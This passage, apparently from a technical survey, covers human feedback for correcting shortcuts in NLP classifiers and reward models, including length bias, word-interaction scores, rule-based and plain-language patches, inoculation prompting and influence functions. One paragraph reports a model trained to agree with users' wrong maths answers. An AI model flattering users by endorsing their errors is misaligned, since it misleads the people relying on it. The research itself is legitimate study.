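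An experiment with practising lawyers shows how hard it is to separate a preference for quality from a preference for length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and lawyers chose between pairs of them. The better document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. For 300 of the pairs, the researchers then kept the excellent document and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. When the same lawyers judged these pairs again, they preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

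Suppose that reversing the difference in length reverses only the part of the preference that depends on length. With $L$ for that part and $Q$ for everything else, in percentage points,

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

The solution is $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the better document. The estimate is imprecise, and everything else could account for anywhere from 6% to 57%. It also doesn't show that the lawyers were biased. Yang and colleagues point out that the longer documents may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds. In the original comparisons, a larger difference in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the better document. That is consistent with a habit of favouring the longer text, but also with extra pages adding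 less and less.

Whether length is a shortcut may also depend on what the label is for. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that people preferred longer answers to clinical questions even when those answers were no better on the qualities that matter for safety. Length is useful information if the reward model only has to predict what people will prefer, but it is a shortcut if developers use the same scores to choose safe medical advice, even though the model and the data are the same.

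A blanket correction such as "ignore length" would therefore often be wrong, even in a feedback language that allowed it. Fein and colleagues chose a more careful target, which is that length should make no difference when correctness is held fixed. Even this may be too strict, because a reader can reasonably prefer a short correct solution to a long one. The fault is preferring a wrong solution because of its length. To explain that, a person has to mention length, correctness and which of them takes priority.

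## Feedback that states a relation: interaction scores, rules and plain language

When people can correct a classifier freely, much of what they say cannot be expressed by marking words. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, gave 13 students without a computer science background printed emails that a program had sorted into four folders, along with an explanation of each decision. The students could write or say whatever they thought would help. The researchers grouped the students' 331 suggestions into six kinds.

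| Kind of suggestion | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 175 | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Change a word's weight | 39 | 12% | "Payroll" should rank above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 34 | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine words | 17 | 5% | Treat a first and last name together |
| Use relations | 14 | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
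| Other | 52 | 16% | Allow "not" in the program's rules |

Word-level feedback could express the suggestions in the first two rows, about 65% of the total. "Relations" means links between messages or people's roles in the company, not relations between the words of a text. One student's suggestion, that punctuation typos would be a sign of personal mail, came close to a whole-text cue.

These shares don't show how often people would mention overlap or length, because sorting email depends mostly on vocabulary. The shares also depended on which explanations the students saw, so someone who sees only highlighted words will probably talk mostly about words. Explanations that listed keywords produced 69% of the suggestions about weights, while explanations that showed a similar email produced 63% of the suggestions about combining words.

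### Scores for pairs of words

The smallest step beyond word scores is to score pairs. As with Shapley values, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are visible. The *interaction* of words $i$ and $j$ is the effect of revealing both, minus the effects of revealing each alone:

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = \bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T)\bigr] - \bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr] - \bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

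Here $T$ is the set of words that are already visible. If the two words contribute independently, the result is 0.

In the earlier invented example, the premise and the hypothesis both consist of the words *a* and *b*. Model A measures overlap, model B measures length, and every word scores 1/4 under both. Under model A, revealing one copy of *a* without the other adds nothing, but revealing both adds 1/2, so their interaction is 1/2. Under model B, the two copies add 1/4 each and 1/2 together, so their interaction is 0.

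| Pair | Model A (overlap) | Model B (length) |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies of *a* | 1/2 | 0 |
| The two copies of *b* | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0 | 0 |

Pair scores therefore distinguish two models that word scores could not. They also let the person object to the links between repeated words in model A. They give the person nothing to correct in model B, because it counts words one at a time and so has no interactions.

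Pair scores can also fail to separate models. Suppose model C outputs 1 if every hypothesis word has a match in the premise, and 0 otherwise. Model D outputs 1 if the two sentences contain at least four words in total, and 0 otherwise. Both models output 1 for the full text and 0 when any word is masked.

The interaction now depends on which other words are visible, so a single score for the pair has to be an average. The *Shapley interaction index* takes this average for a text of $n$ words:

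$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{(n-|T|-2)!\,|T|!}{(n-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(T)$$

With four words, a pair's interaction is 1 when the other two words are visible and 0 otherwise. The weight for that case is 0! × 2! / 3!, or 1/3. So all six pairs score 1/3 under both models, although one checks for matches and the other counts words.

The six scores add up to 2, twice the model's output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) credits this index to Grabisch and Roubens and points out that its scores need not add up to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed an index whose scores do. It gives each pair 1/6, for a total of 1, but it still doesn't distinguish model C from model D.

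Scoring groups of three or four words would not help either. The two models give the same output however this text is masked, so no score based on masking it can tell them apart. Telling them apart requires new words. If *c* and *d* replace the words of the hypothesis, model C's output falls to 0 and model D's stays at 1.

Even when pair scores reveal overlap, they are an awkward way to correct it. A premise of 20 words and a hypothesis of 10 make 435 word pairs, 200 of them across the two sentences. The person would also have to go through every text separately, as with marks on single words.

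The more serious difficulty is that the task needs some of these interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect a good question-answering model to match words in the question with words in the passage, and expect these matches to show up as interactions. Similarly, an NLI model has to connect the two mentions of dogs to work out that "Dogs bark and birds sing" entails "Dogs bark". If a person asks for that interaction to be 0, the model can no longer use the match as a shortcut, but it also can't compare the sentences properly. So although pair-level feedback can pick out the matches in a text, it does not express the overlap shortcut.

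### From a written explanation to a rule

People can state a pattern once as a rule, and a program can then look for it in other texts. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) suggested "soft" logical rules as a way for people to state what a model should rely on. A model can break a soft rule but is penalised for doing so. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a similar system, REMOTE, in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*. An earlier method, in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), penalised a classifier for relying on the names of social groups, while REMOTE lets people describe the context in which a word matters.

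The aim is to adapt a classifier to a new kind of text without access to its original training data:

1. A person sees a text from the new domain with the classifier's word scores highlighted. They label it and describe any fault they find.
2. A parser turns the description into a rule, $B \rightarrow H$, where $B$ is the pattern and $H$ is the requested change.
3. A program searches unlabelled texts for the pattern.
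4. The researchers retrain the classifier with a penalty that enforces the requested change wherever the pattern matched.

In one example, a classifier labelled "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive and gave "distressing" a low score. According to the explanation, the important words are "distressing" (negative), "than" and "attractive" (positive), they follow one another in that order, and the score for "distressing" should increase. This rule includes the order of the words, which a set of highlights cannot convey.

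The parser recognises 301 common expressions, such as "directly after", and translates them into 83 logical conditions. The annotators could rephrase an explanation or add expressions until the parser accepted it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) had found in *Learning to Annotate* that people word explanations in many different ways, so systems that apply them literally miss many relevant texts.

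For the same reason, REMOTE can match patterns approximately. With synonyms allowed, the rule above also matches "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". Distances are flexible too. If a rule allows a distance of $d_{\text{ref}}$ words and the actual distance $d$ is larger, the match gets a confidence of

$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d-d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}|+1}\right)^2,\; 0\right)$$

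So if the rule says "within 3 words" and the words are 7 apart, the confidence is 0.75.

The quantity that training minimises combines the ordinary loss with penalties on word scores and pair scores:

$$L = L' + \alpha\left[\sum_{c}\sum_{p}\bigl(\phi^c(p) - t^c_p\bigr)^2 + \sum_{c}\sum_{p,q}\bigl(\varphi^c(p,q) - \tau^c_{p,q}\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $L'$ is the classification loss on the matched texts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalties. For class $c$, $\phi^c(p)$ is the importance of a word or phrase $p$, and $\varphi^c(p,q)$ is the interaction between $p$ and $q$. The targets $t$ and $\tau$ are 1 if the person wanted a higher score and 0 if they wanted a lower one.

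Yao and colleagues define the interaction as the change in the importance of $p$ when $q$ is masked. If importance is the drop in output when a word is masked, this is the same as $\delta_{pq}(T)$ above, with every other word visible.

REMOTE was tested on hate speech detection and sentiment classification, using explanations written by three computer science graduate students. The table shows F1 scores, which here balance missed cases against false alarms, for a large version of BERT on the new domain.

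| | HatEval to Gab posts | Stormfront to Gab posts | Amazon music reviews to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation time | 80 minutes | 94 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Explanations written | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Original classifier | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| Best alternative, using labels that took the same time | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| REMOTE | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| Trained on all labels in the new domain | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

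Explanations were therefore a better use of the annotators' time than labels, although in the first column the difference from the best alternative was not statistically significant. *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar advantage in question answering. With 26 explanations, the system scored 70.14 F1 on SQuAD, comparable to ordinary training on 1,100 labelled examples.

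However, much of REMOTE's gain comes from new labels. When a text matches a rule, the system also copies to it the label that the annotator gave the original text. Without the copied labels, the F1 scores in the table were 37.5, 45.7 and 89.4.

Yao and colleagues tested the penalties separately on a smaller version of BERT, without the copied labels. The penalty on pair scores, which matters most for relational shortcuts, contributed less than the penalty on word scores.

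| Penalty | HatEval to Gab, F1 | Stormfront to Gab, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 29.5 | 42.1 |
| Word scores only | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Pair scores only | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Both | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Adding pair scores to word scores raised F1 by 3.1 and 1.1 points, but results varied between runs by about that much or more. Pair scores also did not reliably reduce unfairness. Unfairness here means how far the rate of false alarms for sentences that mention particular groups differs from the overall rate. In the HatEval experiment, it fell from 115.6 to 39.8 with the penalty on word scores, but rose to 170.7 with the penalty on pair scores alone.

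### Overlap, length and grammar as rules

It is easy to write the shortcuts that defeat word-level feedback as conditions, provided that the rule language has the right parts.

| Shortcut | Condition | What the rule language needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | For every word in the hypothesis, there is an identical word in the premise | Variables that range over words, "every" and "there is", and a way to refer to each sentence |
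| Subsequence | The hypothesis words occur next to each other and in the same order in the premise | Variables that range over positions |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete subtree of the premise's parse tree | A parser |
| Length | The text has more than $n$ words | Counting, and a value for $n$ |
| Position | The answer is in the first sentence | A way to split the passage into sentences |
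| Grammatical pattern | A determiner, an adjective, a noun and a verb occur in a row | A part-of-speech tagger |

REMOTE has some of these parts. Its annotators could refer to parts of speech, the distance between two words, and one word modifying another. But its published examples describe a few particular words in one sentence, and none makes a claim about every word in a text or counts words. Extending the language to do so would not be difficult, because a short program can check any of the conditions above.

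Approximate matching needs more thought. REMOTE combines two conditions with confidences $z_1$ and $z_2$ by computing $\max(z_1 + z_2 - 1, 0)$. If seven of a hypothesis's eight words occur in the premise, seven conditions have a confidence of 1 and one has a confidence of 0. The combined confidence is then 0, the same as if the sentences had no words in common.

This matters because models probably learn from partial overlap too. A condition on the proportion of shared words, such as "at least 80%", would avoid the problem, but someone has to choose the percentage.

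Deciding what the rule should change once the condition is met is harder. A REMOTE rule can supply a label or specify higher or lower scores, and neither is right for overlap. The rule "If every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, the label is not entailment" would be wrong for 89% of the MultiNLI training examples that meet the condition. Lowering the scores for repeated pairs would prevent the model from comparing the sentences.

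The person wants to say that the condition should not count as evidence for the label. Enforcing that requires a different kind of training, such as using the rule as the input to a bias-only model.

Some useful corrections also contain terms that no simple program can check. A person correcting a reward model might say that length should make no difference between two equally correct answers. A program can easily count words, but deciding whether two answers are equally correct is most of the reward model's task. A program could therefore apply this rule only where something else, such as an answer key, settles correctness.

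### Corrections in plain language

A language model can check conditions that are too vague for a parser. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) lets developers correct a classifier with sentences called patches, which have the form "If *c*, then *q*", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This patch should apply to a review that calls the tacos "the bomb" but not to a report of a real bomb in a restaurant, and a list of words cannot make that distinction.

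Their system adds two components to the original classifier $f$. The *gate* $g(x, c)$ estimates the probability that the condition $c$ is true of the text $x$. The *interpreter* $\mathcal{I}(x, q)$ predicts the label again, taking the consequence $q$ into account. The final prediction is a weighted average:

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\cdot \mathcal{I}(x,q) + \bigl[1 - g(x,c)\bigr]\cdot f(x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives the taco review a 20% chance of being positive. If the gate's output is 0.9 and the interpreter's is 95%, the final probability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or 87.5%. If the gate's output is 0, the probability stays at 20%.

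Some patches give the label directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". These override the classifier and don't need the interpreter. Others give a hint, such as "food is good", which the interpreter has to combine with the rest of the review.

The researchers trained both components on synthetic sentences and patches made from templates. Some sentences contained invented words, as in "The food at the restaurant was wug", and the patch stated whether "wug" is good or bad. The word's meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could get the answer right only by reading the patch. Afterward, developers could add or remove patches without retraining. If there are several patches, the system uses the one with the highest gate value.

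Murty and colleagues first tested the system on sentences designed to reveal superficial use of a patch. For example, a patch about weird food should change the prediction for "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" but not for "The waiter was weird". Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct predictions when the patch applied, followed by the percentage of predictions that stayed the same when it didn't.

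| Method | Sentiment, overriding patch | Sentiment, hint | Finding married couples, hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no patch | 50.0 / – | 59.1 / – | 14.5 / – |
| Patch written as a text-matching rule | 50.0 / 100 | 59.9 / 100 | 45.8 / 88.1 |
| Patch pasted into the model's input | 68.7 / 63.8 | 64.3 / 85.4 | 13.9 / 87.6 |
| Gate and interpreter | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 47.2 / 92.6 |

For sentiment, the gate and interpreter worked perfectly. Text-matching rules had almost no effect because they could not match "pizza" to "food". Pasting the patch into the input helped somewhat but also changed many predictions that should have stayed the same. For married couples, the gate and interpreter did only slightly better than text matching.

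The patches also helped on real reviews from Yelp, a site where customers review businesses. In one test, the researchers chose reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, and used patches to specify which should determine the label. The model followed the patch on 79.6% of the reviews where it applied, compared with 52.1% for the original model. Ordinary accuracy gains were smaller, because the original model already did well:

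- Two patches about star ratings raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.5% on reviews containing the word "star".
- Patches about slang raised it from 89.1% to 93.2% on reviews with words such as "bomb" and "dope".
- Two patches raised it from 89.6% to 90.1% on a separate set of clothing reviews.

The largest gain on an ordinary benchmark was in relation extraction, where the model had to decide whether a text shows that two people are married. Seven patches, such as "If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a son, then label is positive", raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9.

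Six of the seven patches lowered the score on their own, because the gate often used them on the wrong texts. They worked better together because the system could choose the most suitable one. Even then, the chosen patch actually applied to the text in only 42.9% of the cases where the system changed a prediction, and in 72.3% of the cases where the change produced the correct answer.

The patches refer to what a text says about food, service, clothes or families, and none concerns overlap, length or word order. The closest are the patches about parents and children, where exchanging the two names reverses the meaning. When the system changed a prediction because "$p_1$ is the daughter of $p_2$", the condition was true 71.4% of the time. For "$p_2$ is the daughter of $p_1$", it was true only 6.3% of the time, and the two patches about sons showed a similar difference. The gate may have responded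 to the mention of a daughter without distinguishing whose daughter she was. If so, a patch about subjects and objects in NLI would have the same problem.

Length would probably be difficult too. Murty and colleagues expected their system to generalise poorly to new types of patch, such as one that requires counting. A developer could write new templates about length and train the gate on them, but would have to think of length in advance.

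Like REMOTE's rules, these patches specify a conclusion to draw when a condition is true. "If the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, then ignore the repetition" is grammatical English, but it contains no label and no hint about the text, so the interpreter's training would not prepare it to use the sentence.

### Naming the shortcut during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) uses plain language in the opposite way, to tell the model to use the shortcut. The method adds an instruction to the training prompts requesting the unwanted behaviour, then omits it when people use the model. If the instruction already produces the behaviour, training is less likely to teach the model to behave that way without it.

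In one of their experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model, learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all the others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this shortcut, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the shortcut easier to learn.

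To inoculate the model, the researchers added sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". They tried six versions and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and even the worst did much better than training with ordinary prompts.

The instruction worked much better when it named the right cue than when a sentence of the same form named food or shoe size, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Stating the pattern as a fact worked better than telling the model to give those reviews higher scores, and saying that ambiance was one of the listed categories worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". The method also worked for a shortcut based on food when the prompts listed no topics, so it does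 not depend on an explicit label for the cue.

Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the effect:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\bigl(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}}\bigr)$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ measure how strongly the model shows the unwanted behaviour with an ordinary prompt, before and after training. $T^{*}$ is the level the training data reward, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the untrained model shows with the added instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary prompts.

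Suppose a model starts at 10, the training data reward a level of 90, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training raises the behaviour to 90. If the added instruction already raises it to 70, training has to add only 20, and the model ends at 30 when the instruction is absent.

The formula implies that developers can compare instructions before training by checking how strongly each one produces the behaviour. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the instruction worked in the restaurant experiment, but only 0.57 to 0.69 in the other settings. It failed completely for one model that did not follow the instructions.

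The paper also tests the method on brevity, a property of the whole text. After training on answers that were both playful and brief, with prompts that asked for brief answers, GPT-4.1 mini was nearly as playful as with ordinary training but had learned almost none of the brevity. This is encouraging for shortcuts based on length, although brevity here was a property of the model's own answers and not a cue for choosing a label.

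When the training answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy. Wichers and colleagues explain that playful answers also tend to be empathetic. The same could happen with overlap, since an instruction that makes a model match words may also make it compare sentences in ways the task needs.

Describing the unwanted behaviour slightly wrongly can also correct a different behaviour. In an experiment on mathematics questions, the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with users' wrong answers. Training prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. In the same experiment, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made that instruction much less effective.

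Their tests did not include shortcuts based on overlap, word order or input length. For NLI, the obvious instruction would be "If the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the answer is entailment". A developer could first check whether this instruction makes an untrained model label pairs like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" as entailment. If it doesn't, the formula predicts little benefit from training with the instruction.

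### Saying it and having the model obey

Plain-language feedback can describe nearly any shortcut, including relations and exceptions, but it still has to change the model's behavior.

In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried adding a sentence at test time that told the model reviews can have any score regardless of category. This correction is accurate and easy to understand, but it made only a small difference to a model that had already learned the shortcut. Describing the shortcut in the training prompts, as though it were true, made a large difference.

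Murty and colleagues found a related problem when they pasted patches into the input. The model often reacted to a patch without applying its condition. They saw the same failure in the largest models of 2022, such as GPT-3. Current models follow instructions much better, so this result may no longer hold, but a changed answer still doesn't prove that the model understood the patch.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) found that prompts irrelevant to the task can steer language models towards a range of behaviours, so an improvement after "ignore the length" might have little to do with length. The models tested had between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may react differently. A simple way to check whether the mention of length matters is to compare the instruction with irrelevant ones, as Wichers and colleagues did with shoe size.

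Applying feedback strictly can also make a model worse. Stumpf and colleagues took the suggestions about words and weights from their study and built them into an email classifier as constraints. If a student had rejected a word, the classifier could no longer use it. Compared with a classifier that learned only from the students' corrected folders, accuracy was on average about 5% lower when the feedback came from keyword explanations and about 3% lower when it came from explanations that showed similar emails. Some of the suggestions repeated what the classifier had already learned, and others made it worse.

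A test of the instruction "shared words are not evidence of entailment" should report accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs separately, as with HANS, because a model that just answers "no" more often would improve on the non-entailed pairs and get worse on the entailed ones.

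## Feedback through examples

A person can correct a model through examples, either by judging the training examples behind its predictions or by writing new ones. Unlike rules and instructions, examples don't require the person to describe the shortcut in words. An example contains both sentences in full, so it includes their overlap, length and grammar even if nobody mentions them.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

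Before asking people about training examples, a system has to find the ones that influenced a given prediction. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for several hundred thousand examples would take far too long.

An *influence function* estimates the effect without retraining. It is the estimated change in the loss of a prediction, per unit of extra weight, when a training example gets slightly more weight. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, give a formula for the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$, which in shorter notation is

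$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx -\,g_{\text{test}} \cdot H^{-1} g_z$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction in which changing the trained model's parameters would raise that loss. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves. It turns the push into an actual change in the parameters. They move less where the loss curves sharply, because moving there would spoil the fit to the other examples.
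- $g_{\text{test}}$, the gradient of the loss on the test example, turns the change in the parameters into a change in that loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the training gradient is 3, the curvature is 6 and the test gradient is 2. Per unit of extra weight on $z$, the parameter moves by −3/6 = −0.5 and the test loss changes by 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The loss falls, so $z$ is a helpful example.

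The formula does not refer to individual words, so Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, expected such methods to capture properties that word scores miss, such as text length and overlap.

### Influential examples for a HANS pair

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared influential examples with word scores. They trained BERT on 10,000 sentiment examples and another 10,000 from MultiNLI. They calculated the loss for the model's predicted label and reversed the sign, so a positive score means a training example supports the prediction.

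If word scores and influence explain the same prediction, training examples that contain a high-scoring word should be influential. This was true for sentiment, but the trend was reversed for NLI. In another test, the researchers deleted one word from the input and recalculated the influence scores. The table shows how much of the top 0.1% of influential examples stayed the same.

| Deleted word | Sentiment | NLI |
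|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middling score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the list most. This was true for sentiment, but for natural language inference (NLI), deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list more.

The disagreement does not show which explanation is wrong. Han and colleagues scored words by gradient times input, which did poorly on BERT when Bastings and colleagues tested it with planted shortcuts. A better scoring method might have agreed more closely with influence.

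The individual examples are more telling. For one HANS pair, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis was "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment. These were among the most influential training examples:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | Entailment | Supports |
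| Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | Entailment | Supports |
| H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | Non-entailment | Opposes |

None of the listed examples is about managers or secretaries, but in each one the two sentences share most of their words. Someone reading the list could suspect that word overlap is the shortcut without seeing any highlighted words.

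To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted the overlap of every training example against its influence score $s$ and fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{overlap} = a + b\,s + c\,s^2$$

A large positive $c$ means overlap is higher among examples with a strong influence in either direction than among those with little influence. The average $c$ was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that the model labelled as entailed and 0.00330 for those it labelled as non-entailed. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs it was only 0.00065.

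The researchers call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model exploited a cue. One reason for caution is that influential examples may simply resemble the test example. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so similar training examples will have high overlap too, even if the model worked out the answer from the grammar. The nearly equal values for the two predicted labels fit this reading, because a model that followed the overlap shortcut would not have answered "non-entailment".

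The measure responds when the cue changes. When the researchers inserted "not" into the hypotheses of entailed HANS pairs, the value for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the value for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. But someone has to think of a cue, such as overlap or negation, before measuring it.

### Asking a person which examples are alike

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, who doubted that word-level feedback would help with NLI, helped to develop a system that asks about training examples instead. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, describe the procedure:

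1. Train BERT on MultiNLI with two labels, entailment and non-entailment.
2. Choose five validation examples, called anchors, either at random or by hand. The hand-picked anchors fit the overlap or the subsequence heuristic.
3. For each anchor, find the 10 or 20 most helpful training examples, meaning those that would most reduce the loss on the anchor if they had more weight.
4. Show a person the anchor, the model's prediction and one of these training examples, and ask how similar the two examples are, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). "Similar" means that they share the same heuristic or artifact.
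5. Make ten altered copies of the training example for each point of the score, by replacing words with synonyms or by translating the text into another language and back. A score of 3 gives 30 copies, all with the original label.
6. Train the model further on the copies.

One expert user made all 100 judgments, with 20 examples for each anchor. The table shows HANS accuracy in per cent, first on entailed and then on non-entailed pairs, averaged over three training runs. All versions with copies used 20 examples per anchor, and in those without ratings every example had a score of 5.

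| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.6 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.3 | 99.0 / 5.7 |
| Ratings, random anchors | 98.1 / 2.1 | 98.5 / 4.2 | 97.2 / 19.2 |
| No ratings, hand-picked anchors | 99.3 / 3.8 | 99.2 / 4.0 | 95.0 / 32.3 |
| Ratings, hand-picked anchors | 92.7 / 20.8 | 99.2 / 18.8 | 90.8 / 41.6 |

The full method gained more on non-entailed pairs than it lost on entailed ones. Its average accuracy over the two labels rose from 50% to 57% for overlap, from 51% to 59% for subsequence and from 52% to 66% for constituent. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to the original. But even the best result on non-entailed pairs was below 50%, the score for guessing.

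The overlap result looks weaker when compared with McCoy and colleagues' 100 training runs, in which ordinary BERT averaged 28% on non-entailed overlap pairs without feedback. The training set-ups differed, and the HILDIF experiment started from an unusually low score. The subsequence and constituent results are more convincing because they exceed the highest scores from the 100 runs, 14% and 24% respectively.

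Ratings helped with the overlap and subsequence heuristics only when the anchors were hand-picked. Zylberajch and colleagues explain that the training examples found for random anchors often fitted several heuristics or none, which made them hard to compare. The expert therefore had to recognise the heuristics already, both to choose anchors and to judge similarity. Rating examples spares the expert from writing a rule but still requires knowing what is wrong. The ratings also don't give the model a reason, since they only change how many copies of each example it trains on.

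HILDIF uses a faster way to find influential examples, which Guo and colleagues developed. They searched only among examples that the model represented as similar to the test example, and they simplified the estimate of the Hessian. On four processors, finding the influential examples for one prediction took about 1.5 minutes instead of more than two hours.

They also used influence to correct a MultiNLI model without human ratings, by repeatedly training it on the examples most helpful to a small set of anchors. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8 points, about 2.5 points more than it did from training on the anchors themselves. However, the anchors came from HANS, so the method already had labelled examples of the failure. On the overlap part of HANS, the loss improved but accuracy did not, so the 2.5 points are not evidence that the method repaired the overlap shortcut.

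### Flagging labels that reward length

More recently, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to the preference data used to train reward models. They took 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on these data and tried to find the reversed labels.

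In this method, a person points out the length shortcut by choosing validation examples. The researchers chose pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short, then looked for training pairs that raised the loss on them. This ranked a reversed pair above an unaltered one about 80% of the time. Other ranking methods, such as using the reward model's uncertainty, did so about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With validation pairs from a different dataset, the figure was 62%.

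The method also found errors that were already in the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Another 38 of the suspicious labels were correct and 15 were ties, so a person would still need to check the labels before reversing them.

Overlap in MultiNLI is a harder case, because the individual labels are mostly right and such a search would flag little. The remedy is to change the balance of the data by adding examples or reweighting them, as some methods with a bias-only model do.

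### How far to trust the estimates

Influence functions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the training loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction like a bowl. A neural network's loss does not have this shape, so *FASTIF* and the other methods above depend on approximations that may fail.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of test example. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments because the proposed reason for the fragility was still unclear.

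Kocijan and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on SNLI, estimated each training example's influence on the loss for MultiNLI, and then trained the model again on only part of SNLI. Keeping either the examples ranked most helpful or those ranked most harmful worked much worse than keeping random ones, although the most helpful should have worked better. Examples from the middle of the ranking did about as well as random ones or slightly better. Noise would not produce such large drops, so the scores clearly measured something, but Kocijan and Bowman could not determine what it was.

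Han and colleagues got better results with BERT. When they removed the 10% of examples that most supported an NLI prediction and retrained the model, its confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. This supports the ranking as a whole. But they removed 1,000 examples at a time, and errors in individual scores can average out over that many more easily than over the perhaps 20 examples that a person giving feedback sees.

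Min, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may become less accurate as models grow, and that checking them against exact values is not feasible for large language models. Using several methods offers some protection. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of which data mattered, and that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

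Another option is to highlight the part of a training example that made it influential. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) does this for images and reports that it revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary explanations missed. The same training photograph of a person and a dog got different highlights depending on which of the two appeared in the test image. For text, this would help show what a cluster of influential examples has in common when the cue is a word, but not when the cue is length, because the highlights would still fall on words.

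### Writing a counterexample

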